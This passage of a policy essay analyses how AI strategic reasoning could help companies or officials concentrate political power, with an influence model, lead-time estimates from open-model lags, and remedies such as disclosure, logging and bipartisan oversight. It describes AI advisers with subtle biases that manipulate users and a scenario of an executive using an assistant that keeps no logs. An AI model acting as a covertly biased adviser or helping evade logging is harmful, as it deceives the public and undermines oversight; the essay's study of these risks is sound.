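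The first commenter had assumed that the scenario's AI was only somewhat better than people at politics. After learning that it was meant to be "wildly superhuman", the commenter thought the manipulation was more likely than not to succeed. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI can become that good at politics, and how soon. Results in mathematics or programming can't settle this, because politics gives much less feedback.

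People might also refuse to trust AI advisers. Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that ordinary users already expect ChatGPT to be biased about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people once distrusted the internet too, and that events may soon move too fast to follow without AI. She also thinks journalists and judges matter more than the average user as checks on power. People would stop using an obviously biased adviser, which would limit the damage, so she worries more about a bias too slight to make them stop. Comparing advice from several independent companies' systems could expose such a bias, but only while several companies have good enough systems.

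The strongest objection seems to be that almost everybody would lose, including most people who are powerful now, and that the powerful would use their money and access to fight back. But Hadshar expects some of them to be distracted by war or unemployment, and others to accept a share of the profits. She also thinks it may be hard to distinguish ordinary collusion from a permanent loss of power. Recent experience is somewhat reassuring, since the AI industry's large political donations quickly led to donations on the other side. But super PACs have to report their donors, whereas no law would have required anyone to disclose that a chief executive was using an unreleased model to plan a campaign.

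Lasting control would also take several victories, for example over regulators, courts, competitors and voters. In the contest model, when only one side could use strategic reasoning for free, its chance of winning rose from 50 percent to between 54 and 83 percent, depending on the assumptions. If contests were independent, its chance of winning five in a row would be between 5 and 39 percent, compared with 3 percent at even odds. Real contests affect one another. A group that has captured a regulator will find the next fight easier, but opponents who have lost twice have a strong reason to join forces.

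### A company, an official and an outsider

The effect of automating strategic reasoning depends on what an actor already has. Suppose an actor's influence is the square root of its position multiplied by its strategic ability, where position covers access, money and relationships. An increase in either one then adds more influence for an actor who has more of the other. The scores below are arbitrary and only illustrate the mechanism.

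| Actor | Position | Strategy now | Influence now | Influence if everyone's strategy scores 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 25 | 64 | 40 | 50 |
| Incumbent official | 100 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Outsider | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If everyone has access to good strategy, the outsider's influence grows by the largest percentage, but the official gains the most in absolute terms and overtakes the company. To catch up, the company would need exclusive use of a strategist four times as good as everyone else's.

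An AI company can already afford good lobbyists, so automated strategic reasoning would mainly let it work on more bills at once. Its unreleased models would help most on obscure provisions, where rivals with weaker systems might not realise what a clause does. On prominent issues, it would still face organised opponents, and political spending usually brings low returns. It would also still depend on officials for permits and contracts, and having some of the best AI in the world did not protect Anthropic from an official with legal authority. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning about how AI could concentrate power. Anthropic wanted assurances that its models wouldn't be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's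 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

Incumbent officials have the access that others pay for, and often some control over the agenda, but they are short of time and expert staff, and AI can make up much of that shortage. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the people. With enough AI workers, a leader could use those powers fully, and could investigate opponents for minor offences that usually go unpunished. The leader wouldn't need exclusive access to AI. Hadshar makes a similar point that a head of state could make government AI systems personally loyal even if several evenly matched companies supplied them. An ordinary committee chair gains much less than a president, because hundreds of colleagues have the same tools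 and can outvote the chair.

An outsider with a publicly available model can do analysis that most small groups could never afford before, but someone in the legislature still has to act on it. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to take control of anything, and matter mainly as a check on those who might. To act as a check, they often need only notice what is happening and tell a journalist or a powerful rival, which takes fewer contacts than changing a law.

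An alliance between a company and an official would be more dangerous than either alone, because each has what the other lacks. In the example, an official with sole use of the company's better strategist would have an influence of 200, twice what the official has when everyone's tools are equal. Kastner's executive ends up in such an alliance, as adviser to a president he helped to elect.

### How long would a lead have to last?

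The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough idea of how long an advantage lasts. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements from the research group Epoch AI, put the best open models about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025. By May 2026 the average lag for the year was four months, and Epoch AI compared the difference in ability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, the lag in hacking skills was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on the questions.

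None of these tests measures political strategy, and they compare open models only with closed models that have been released. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If it does this for three months, and open models take another four to catch up, people who rely on open models will be seven months behind the company. Most outsiders can pay for the best released model, so they would be only three months behind. Open models matter most to people whom the companies refuse to serve.

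A Congress lasts 24 months, and even the fast-moving GENIUS Act took nine months from published draft to signature. A one-time lead of seven months would therefore run out before most campaigns ended. But a company that keeps improving its models might stay seven months ahead for years. Its rivals would always have the tools it had seven months earlier, so its advantage would depend on how much its tools had improved since then. In the contest model, a rival whose tools were nearly as good recovered most of the lost ground. Forethought warns that if AI starts to speed up its own development, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous gap in ability.

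A much shorter lead might be enough for a single bill. Congressional leaders sometimes publish a very long government funding bill only days before the vote, and members who dislike one clause may still vote for the bill to avoid a shutdown. Suppose a company's unreleased model can find a valuable change to such a bill in an hour, while its opponents' tools would need two weeks to work out what the change does. A friendly member could get the change into the text before anyone objected. The company would still need that member, but its lead would have to last only until the vote.

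Most clauses that pass this way would make somebody richer without giving them lasting control, but some would help whoever wrote them keep power. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme" for cases where AI helps a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes too entrenched to reverse. A law might, for example, let AI systems advise government agencies only if they pass a certification test that one company helped write. That company would gain revenue, data and influence over officials, all of which could extend its lead. Forethought also mentions that a leading AI project could stay ahead by lobbying for restrictions on competitors.

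Once such a rule was law, it would be hard to repeal, as existing policy usually is. If each new Congress had a 5 percent chance of repealing it, the rule would have a 77 percent chance of lasting ten years. Rivals might catch up with the company's AI within months and still be unable to undo what the company had done in the meantime. Congress could weaken this effect by giving laws about AI an expiry date. If the certification rule lapsed after two years, its supporters would have to get it passed again, probably against opponents with much better tools than before.

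In Britain, a government with a solid majority can change the law quickly, so a brief advantage may be enough to pass a bad rule. A later majority can repeal the rule just as quickly, but the rule may make that majority less likely to win.

### Remedies and the levers they affect

*Lobbying disclosure* would mostly help opponents choose their targets. An AI strategist, like a human one who never contacts legislators, can stay off the lobbying register. Requiring lobbyists to say whether they use AI would achieve little, because nearly all of them soon will. Requiring them to report which officials they contact and which provisions they want changed would be more useful. Lobbyists for foreign governments already have to disclose their contacts, and Congress could extend that requirement to domestic lobbyists. AI developers could also report any political use of unreleased models and how much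 computing power it took. But quarterly reports would come too late to stop a clause that passes within a week. Detailed reporting would also burden a small charity much more than a bank, so the rules should probably exempt low spenders.

Wider access to strong models would affect information and targeting, the two levers that AI supplies in all three accounts. Forethought recommends making strategic abilities public wherever possible. Where that would be too dangerous, it wants developers to give auditors, civil society groups and legislators from several parties the same access as executives and the head of state. This would directly reduce the advantage of exclusive access, but a rich group would still have an advantage because it could run far more copies of the same model.

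Developers also can't easily share strategic ability without sharing more dangerous abilities. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Releasing the weights of a model that is good at politics may also give people a tool for hacking. Offering the model through a monitored service avoids some of this problem, because the developer can block attacks while still allowing questions about tax law. But the developer then decides who can use the model, so outsiders need some assurance that the developer won't cut off its political opponents.

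Extra staff would give legislatures more information and give people somewhat more access to them, since more aides can hear more people. Forethought wants legislatures to have their own technical experts, partly so that they can oversee AI companies. These experts could also make the comparisons that expose a slightly biased adviser. A legislature could start hiring now, and the staff would be useful even if no one ever tried to seize power. They would help less against an executive who ignored the legislature altogether.

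Limits on how AI developers use their own models for politics would apply most directly to the companies in these accounts. A developer could promise not to use a model for lobbying or campaigning until its customers have it too. The company would give up little, since it could use the previous model in the meantime, and the promise would remove most of the advantage of unreleased systems. It would be hard to enforce, however. Forethought notes that misuse can look much like legal lobbying and may become visible only across many conversations, so it recommends keeping logs and reviewing them later. In the United States, a law restricting a company's lobbying would also face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. A voluntary commitment that outside auditors could check seems more realistic than a law, at least at first.

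The rule would have to cover the chief executive. Kastner's story depends on an assistant that keeps no logs and on employees who give their boss extra permissions when asked. Kastner recommends tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company, and suggests holding the models used inside it to the same published rules as the models the public uses. Hall's proposed limits on AI companies would need similar checks, since a company that can quietly exempt its leaders hasn't given up much power.

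Officials need limits too, because government oversight that makes it harder for a company to seize power could make it easier for officials to do so, as 80,000 Hours warns. A president who could inspect every AI company's political work would learn a great deal about the opposition's plans. Forethought proposes that government AI systems should not serve partisan interests, and that several independent groups should be able to monitor the most powerful systems. For example, a bipartisan committee could receive the logs of the president's AI advisers, and independent auditors, rather than the president's appointees, could check the companies.
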